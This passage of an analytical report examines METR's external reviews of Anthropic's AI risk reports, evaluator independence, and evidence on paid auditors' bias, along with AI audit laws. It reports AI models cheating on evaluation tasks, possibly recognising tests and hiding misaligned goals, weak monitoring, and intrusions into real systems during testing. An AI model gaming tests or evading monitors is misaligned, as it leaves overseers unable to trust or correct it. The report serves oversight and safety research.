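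METR still disagreed with Anthropic mainly in thinking that Opus 4 might have simple misaligned tendencies that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models, and did not think the possibility created a significant risk of sabotage.

### How METR judged the redactions

To judge the passages that Anthropic had removed from the pilot report, METR considered four questions:

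- What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Are its public reasons for removing the material sound?
- Does the result strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Does any of the missing material bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The last question matters most to a reader because a long redaction may hide only harmless technical detail, but the whole argument may depend on a single missing number.

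In 2025 the redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered details such as how the company filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. METR agreed that these details could help competitors. It asked Anthropic to summarize one removed passage, which explained how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic then stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

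METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same four questions in March 2026. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four intellectual-property passages contained commercially sensitive information instead, and that removing the public-safety passage also protected the company's operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The removed material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

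METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the information it shared with METR only in private correspondence. This leaves a gap in the method, because a company can avoid a visible redaction by leaving the fact out of the report from the start.

Anthropic also had rights over what METR published. In 2025 a nondisclosure agreement let it check METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March 2026 Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR wanted such checks to be limited to redactions in future.

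A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers may soften their text in advance. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked why if no review had appeared.

### Two reviews of claims about Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, received METR's comments on 25 February, and sent a revised report on 3 March. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. With both reviews public, readers can see what Anthropic corrected, which was largely hidden in 2025. Two significant issues and six minor ones were in the first version but not the second.

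METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It agreed with three of the four main claims behind this conclusion. It was uncertain about the fourth, which was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

One reason was that the model might recognise that it was being tested and behave accordingly. Another was that Anthropic had missed some misbehaviour in its assessment. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR had not used identical procedures to look for cheating in the two models.

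METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it at launch. METR's agreement in March therefore does not mean that the claim was equally well supported when Anthropic made its decision.

METR also objected to how Anthropic had used a staff survey. The report stated that none of 16 participants believed better software and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but was unsure how much. Even a friendly follow-up would bias the result if it went only to people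 who had said yes, because nobody would correct those who had wrongly said no.

In May 2026, METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR objected to the flawed survey, in which a missing answer was counted as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

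METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the section. METR still found the support for the section's conclusion inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

By May, METR had agreed three times that a risk was very low, but it had gone from judging Anthropic's arguments mostly adequate to judging them inadequate. This does not prove that Anthropic's reports were getting worse, because METR was examining different arguments about more capable models and had more practice at finding faults.

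### A pilot with four companies

In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies rather than single models and combine the results in public reports on the industry. Its first attempt, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

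METR first wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control. No redacted information was important to the public report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The process still depended on the companies' goodwill. METR admits that its need for good relations affected its judgement calls. A company could also leave silently, and if it can do so after seeing a critical private report, the companies that remain may look safer than the industry as a whole. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start and reporting any that leave.

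### The October 2026 terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it aimed to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

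Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, but kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

This is a big change from March. A company with a veto can suppress a bad verdict, but one that can only redact has to let METR publish the verdict, though it can remove the evidence for it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, points out that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

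Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers explain that they had started under an earlier arrangement, so the new terms did not apply. They worked only from the internal version of the August risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

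The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

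A conclusion that risk is low because models have limited capabilities can quickly become outdated, since the company is working to make its models more capable. Risk that is low because of good safeguards may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not find the evidence for this convincing.

It is less clear how far the October terms applied to METR's two November documents. METR worked on them from 12 August to 29 October, so all but the last two weeks came before the announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact, as under the new terms, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The November documents are therefore a poor test of how well the embedded arrangement works.

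### The evidence Anthropic removed in November

METR spent those eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

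The main published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public numbers alone could support a claim that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

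METR had seen better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help anyone trying to do so. But the same details would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic's research was moving too fast for people to supervise.

METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about them. Outside experts might have interpreted the evidence differently,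 but they could not see it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make public. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. He also supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

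METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

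The wording matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further and concludes from the review and Anthropic's policy that the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

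A full external review can be required once a company crosses that threshold. By judging itself just below the threshold, the company also decided that this requirement did not apply. METR reviewed the section anyway, but a company could make the same judgement without any reviewer having seen the private version.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. Gyges makes four main objections.

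The most serious concern is personal ties. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they are close to. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

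METR is also small, with about 35 employees by its own account to the press, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges believes that only a tiny fraction of METR's employees work directly on evaluating models. METR is not fully independent of the industry financially either, because it accepts free use of AI models from the companies and has received funding that Gyges traces to investors in Anthropic. Finally, METR has only the authority that Anthropic gives it, so Anthropic can ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot expel a government supervisor.

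Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have answered the essay directly, though both have made relevant statements. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its November work and used the free AI access mostly for data analysis.

METR has disclosed that "some" of its staff have such personal ties. That is better than silence, but it doesn't tell readers whether any of those staff wrote a particular review. Anthropic's policy for external reviews bars reviewers who have close personal relationships with its employees, so the company accepts at least part of Gyges's point. METR could say in each review whether every author meets that standard.

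Under the October terms, Anthropic can no longer suppress METR's conclusions, which partly addresses the objection about authority. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, though doing so after a critical report would look bad.

The objection about team size is strong if METR is supposed to watch everything Anthropic does, as a bank supervisor might hope to, but weaker if METR tests specific claims. A small team can learn a lot from a sample of records, provided it chooses the sample itself.

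*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, offers another way to deal with a reviewer's possible bias. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could check its judgement, which would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Cotra also thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence.

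Other researchers could notice if METR's friendships led it to read the evidence too generously, as long as they had the evidence too. In November, they lacked most of the important evidence. Cotra's answer to the problem of social ties is therefore weakest for the assessment in which METR had the deepest access.

METR called one report inadequate in May and another far from adequate in October, which a compliant reviewer is unlikely to have done. But Gyges could reply that METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, and that it is easier to criticise a friend's argument than to reject their conclusion. The risk may really have been low, so the record cannot settle whether METR is compliant. METR has come closest to contradicting Anthropic on a matter with consequences in its view that the July models may have crossed the threshold.

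### What companies do with the findings

Anthropic has readily changed its documents in response to METR's objections. It revised the 2025 and March 2026 reports to resolve or answer many of them, and it planned changes to the section METR criticised in May.

It is harder to tell how much Anthropic changed its practices. In October 2025, METR advised the company to avoid training that puts unnecessary pressure on a model's written reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps in this direction for future models. METR also recommended testing Anthropic's monitors against known incidents or models built to misbehave. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes evaluations of its automated monitoring, but METR's reviewers still had doubts in October about how well the monitoring worked.

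Some criticisms recurred. For example, METR warned in October 2025 that the model might recognise Anthropic's tests, and this was part of its main disagreement with the company in March 2026. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its report that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. This disclosure helps readers take the weakness into account but does not remove it.

Anthropic's 2026 report on Opus 4.6 also omitted an explicit condition that its 2025 sabotage report had depended on: that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. The condition mattered because another developer might supervise the model less carefully. METR considered the omission a significant issue and still listed it after Anthropic revised the report on 3 March.

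Each of these reviews came too late to delay the release of the model it covered. METR began examining the Opus 4 report after the model's release, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR finished its second review. The August 2026 report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's reviews of it followed 14 and 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released newer models. An outside finding can still influence the next launch, but only if someone at the company checks whether it applies to the new model.

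Outside review had its clearest practical effect before METR had found anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched its past test records and found three intrusions into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January.

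Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. Six people each reading 100 records a day would need about 2,200 years to read all 481 million, so METR's embedded team will have to rely on automated searches too.

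## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

METR does not charge Anthropic for its reviews. In most industries, the company under review chooses the auditor, pays the fee, and can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. An auditor who reports a problem may therefore lose money. Researchers have measured how much this matters in pollution audits, credit ratings, factory inspections and accounting.

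### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

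Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
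- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges check a sample of plants in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

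In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants under the new system, so the terms of the job, rather than better auditors, explain the more honest reporting.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits exposed plants to severe penalties mainly when their readings were far above the limit. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70 percent of its actions against readings over ten times the limit,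 but in fewer than 10 percent of its actions against readings less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but its timing was not randomised. Back-checks may also have had an effect by themselves, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a back-check.

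The new system did not end false reporting, and the trial lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other industries. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a second reviewer of an AI safety claim usually has to make another judgement.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

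Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. A better grade lets the borrower, or issuer, pay less interest. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging issuers. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so researchers can usefully compare the two.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain or the issuer had more reason to want a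 better rating. Jiang and colleagues note that two studies of more recent ratings, for mortgage-backed securities, had similar findings.

Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that a contract with the issuer should improve the agency's access to non-public information. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the borrower. This makes it harder to explain why the rise was limited to bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, though issuers who badly wanted a better rating may also have shared the most information. AI companies could make a similar argument, since they may tell a reviewer under contract things they would not tell a stranger.

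The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that having issuers pay for credit ratings gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, which they could have done even if every rating was too generous.

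Ratings can also be biased when investors, rather than the rated company, pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

A rating agency's owners can also influence it. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5 percent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated companies in which these shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference was greater for larger and longer-held investments. A reviewer of AI companies should therefore disclose who owns it as well as who pays it.

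### Who pays for factory inspections

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other breaches of their codes of conduct. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

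Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Each extra training course completed by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations.

Short and colleagues compared results at the same factory over time, which accounts for lasting differences between factories. But nobody assigned the payer at random or inspected the factories again to establish the true number of violations. Brands might choose to pay when they expect trouble, although the auditing company's managers told the researchers that brands did not decide this way.

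The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands kept more control. They nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even when a factory paid, the auditing company often had more need to please the brand.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

An auditor may also become biased without intending to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five difficult, invented cases. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Although no real fee was at stake, the first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the second.

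In a second experiment, pairs of participants negotiated the sale of a company, with one agent advising the buyer and another advising the seller. Each agent then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Asked how much their role had influenced their estimates, sellers' agents guessed that it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents that it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these guesses account for only about an eighth of the $7.8 million gap.

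This experiment complicates the case against client fees. Some agents received a flat fee, others a share of the result, and others the chance of future work from the client. The type of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates, and even the agents on a flat fee were biased. Moore and colleagues conclude that working for one side influenced private judgement more than money did. However, the experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

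*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising it. On this view, a reviewer's sincere belief that they are objective is poor evidence that they are. In Gujarat, though, the same audit firms reported more honestly under different terms, so conflicts of interest do not make accurate reporting impossible.

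### When leniency pays

Suppose the company behind Model M hires a commercial reviewer, who discovers that the software stopped every test project after six hours. If the reviewer reports that the safety claim is unsupported, there is a 50 percent chance that the company will take $10 million of future work elsewhere, so an honest report costs the reviewer an expected $5 million.

If the reviewer lets the claim pass, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will expose the mistake, costing the reviewer $30 million in compensation and lost business. The expected cost of leniency is therefore $3 million. A reviewer who cared only about money would save $2 million by being lenient.

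A reviewer gains financially from leniency when *qF* is greater than *dL*. Here *q* is the chance that an adverse finding loses the reviewer future fees worth *F*, and *d* is the chance that someone detects leniency, which would cost the reviewer *L*. If back-checks double the chance of detection to 20 percent, the expected cost of leniency is $6 million and honesty becomes cheaper. The two choices cost the same when the chance of detection is about 17 percent.

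Back-checks can achieve this without covering every review. Suppose a second team examines one review in five and catches half of the lenient ones it examines, or one in ten overall. If other ways of detecting leniency still work one time in ten, the combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. Leniency then has an expected cost of $5.7 million, which is still more than honesty costs.

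The calculation applies to a reviewer who recognises the problem and then decides what to report. If the prospect of future fees also makes the reviewer less likely to notice the six-hour cut-off, the danger is greater than calculated.

### Who pays AI reviewers

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests AI models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But it does get free use of the companies' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens".

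Free credits create a weaker incentive than a fee if they are worth less. If a critical report carried a 50 percent chance of losing credits worth $2 million, the expected loss would be $1 million, a fifth of the commercial reviewer's. METR could remove even this incentive by paying the normal price out of donations, but it would still need the company's permission to see internal records.

Donors may have preferences too. Someone who gives because they worry about AI may be more interested in an alarming finding than a reassuring one, much as the paying investor's position influenced ratings in the experiment. A reviewer with many donors risks less by disappointing one of them.

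Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a closer business relationship with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned. Anthropic acknowledges there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

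Losing one client would hurt Accenture less than it would hurt a small laboratory. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology. That interest would be stronger if it built its clients' systems on Anthropic's models. An investment of this size also makes most sense if AI companies keep inviting Accenture to evaluate their systems. The two companies could publish what Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation, what Accenture earns from projects that use Anthropic's models, and whether the same people work on both. Outsiders could then judge whether Accenture meets Anthropic's standard of financial independence for evaluators.

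Experience in accounting gives some support for limiting the other services that reviewers can sell to the companies they review. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 severely restricted the consulting and other work that American auditors could do for the companies they audit. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says that this has worked so far, but that rating agencies' income from other services is still a source of conflict.

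Reviewers may also grow attached to the company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, who calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The experimental evidence for this is weak. In a third experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their client were not significantly more biased than others. Months in the same office could have a much larger effect, and the factory auditors who returned to the same site reported slightly fewer violations.

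Government institutes do not need fees from AI companies, but a minister who wants those companies to invest in the country may not welcome a damaging report. Public inspectors can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because people thought government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits.

Demand for commercial reviewers will probably grow, partly because some laws will require companies to hire them. Donations may not cover the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. METR is too small to do this for several large companies at once.

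The Gujarat study also suggests checking whether the fee for a commercial review could have paid for the work. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, even without access to internal records. A company that pays for one week of a consultant's time has probably not bought a comparable review.

### Can liability, reputation and professional rules keep reviewers honest?

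One reply is that a reviewer's whole business depends on its reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, describes the argument that no single fee could be worth a rating agency losing investors' confidence. But it also notes that several studies have found higher ratings when issuers pay.

Reputation helps only if the people who choose the reviewer value accuracy. In Gujarat, a plant looking for a favourable report had good reason to hire an auditor known for leniency. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a better record for accuracy could charge more, but this was not enough to make auditors report honestly across the market. Reputation also helps only if mistakes are discovered. A false claim that a model cannot help make a biological weapon might go unexposed for years because nobody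 with access to the model tries to make one.

Liability has a similar limit because a reviewer cannot lose more than it has. If the reviewer of Model M is worth only $12 million, a 20 percent chance of ruin costs it $2.4 million on average, less than the $5 million expected cost of honesty. Back-checks that would keep a large firm honest would not be enough here. Requiring insurance would help victims recover their losses, but it could further weaken the reviewer's incentive to be honest. If an insurer covers $24 million of the original $30 million loss, the reviewer risks only $6 million. To offset this, the insurer would have to inspect the reviewer's work and charge careless firms more.

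Penalties also work poorly against a bias that people do not notice. Moore and colleagues add that an auditor knows the client personally and feels the consequences of an unfavorable report at once, whereas punishment is distant and uncertain.

Professional rules are worth having for other reasons. They can exclude incompetent reviewers, and the factory study suggests that training in audit skills helps people find more problems. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular competence tests, public registers, complaints procedures, published disciplinary decisions and, once the market is mature enough, compulsory insurance.

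Gujarat had strict rules for auditors before the trial. They needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed an inaccurate report. Auditors still filed many false reports, because hardly anyone checked their readings. A professional body for AI reviewers would need the power and money to repeat some of its members' work, not just to wait for complaints.

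### Comparing the remedies

Using the figures for Model M's reviewer, the table compares what honesty and leniency would cost under each remedy on its own.

| Remedy | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $3 million | Leniency pays |
| Pooled fees, but the company still chooses | $5 million | $3 million | The company can still pick someone else next time |
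| Random assignment at a fixed fee | Close to zero | $3 million | The reviewer may lack the right expertise |
| Rotation after a fixed term | $3 million | $3 million | The reviewer may want work from other AI companies |
| Back-checks on one review in five | $5 million | $5.7 million | Someone has to know or find the right answer |

Pooling fees achieves little if the company still chooses its reviewer. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where plants could have kept looking for lenient auditors if they had still chosen their own. But a central fund makes random assignment easier to run and can set a fee that covers the work.

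Random assignment changes the reviewer's incentives the most because the reviewer cannot lose the next contract by displeasing the company. The reviewer could still accept side payments or hope for a job at the company, and random assignment needs enough qualified reviewers to choose from. With only two organisations able to test a model's knowledge of biology, choosing between them at random changes little. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as an auditor of an AI company certainly would. Anthropic has taken a smaller step by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its choice of external reviewers.

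The figure for rotation assumes that three other AI companies might each offer the reviewer $10 million of work, and that an adverse finding creates a 10 percent chance of losing each contract. The expected loss is $3 million, so the reviewer gains nothing either way. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation can fail in practice. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors, which would let an organisation keep its knowledge of a client while new people examine the evidence. A company could also replace half the team each year.

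Back-checks are harder for AI than for pollution because there may be no agreed reading to compare against. One solution is to plant a known flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For Model M, the body that assigns reviewers could have a few test records altered to show an early cut-off and see whether the reviewer finds it. Someone at the company would have to help make the change, so the body should choose a person outside the programme and forbid them to tell the claim owner or the reviewer. The body would also have to reveal the alteration before anyone relied on the records to approve a launch.

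## What do laws and public pledges require of reviewers?

None of the main American or European rules on AI safety creates a body with the power over AI companies it would need to assign reviewers and plant flaws in test records. Where the rules call for outside review, the company chooses the reviewer. The rules differ more in what the reviewer has to check.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely on disclosure instead. In the European Union, companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to have outsiders test their models. Six companies made a looser promise in September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence"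 is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be reviewed? | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody, but large developers must describe how they use outsiders | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with two exceptions | The six signatories |
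| Who picks the reviewer? | The company | The company, if it wants one | The company | The company |
| What does independence mean? | Neither side "has a financial interest in the other party", and pay cannot depend on the result | No test of independence | "Independent external evaluators" with suitable skills and security | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| What may the reviewer see? | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Whatever the company offers | Adequate access to the model and information about it | Not specified |
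| Who receives the report? | The company, then the state and the public in redacted form | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | The company, then the EU's AI Office | An independent committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad one? | Possible fines if the company broke its own framework | No set consequence | The company must weigh it when judging whether the risk is acceptable | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

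### The Illinois audit

SB 315 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

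The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A checkable safety claim needs both a harm and a threshold, and the law defines the harm but lets each company decide how much of the risk to accept.

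SB 315 defines an auditor's independence almost entirely in financial terms. A company cannot hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". It can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend "on the results of the third party's audit". That rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the result. The commercial reviewer of Model M, who risked losing $10 million of future work by reporting the six-hour cut-off, would be just as tempted to leave it out under this law.

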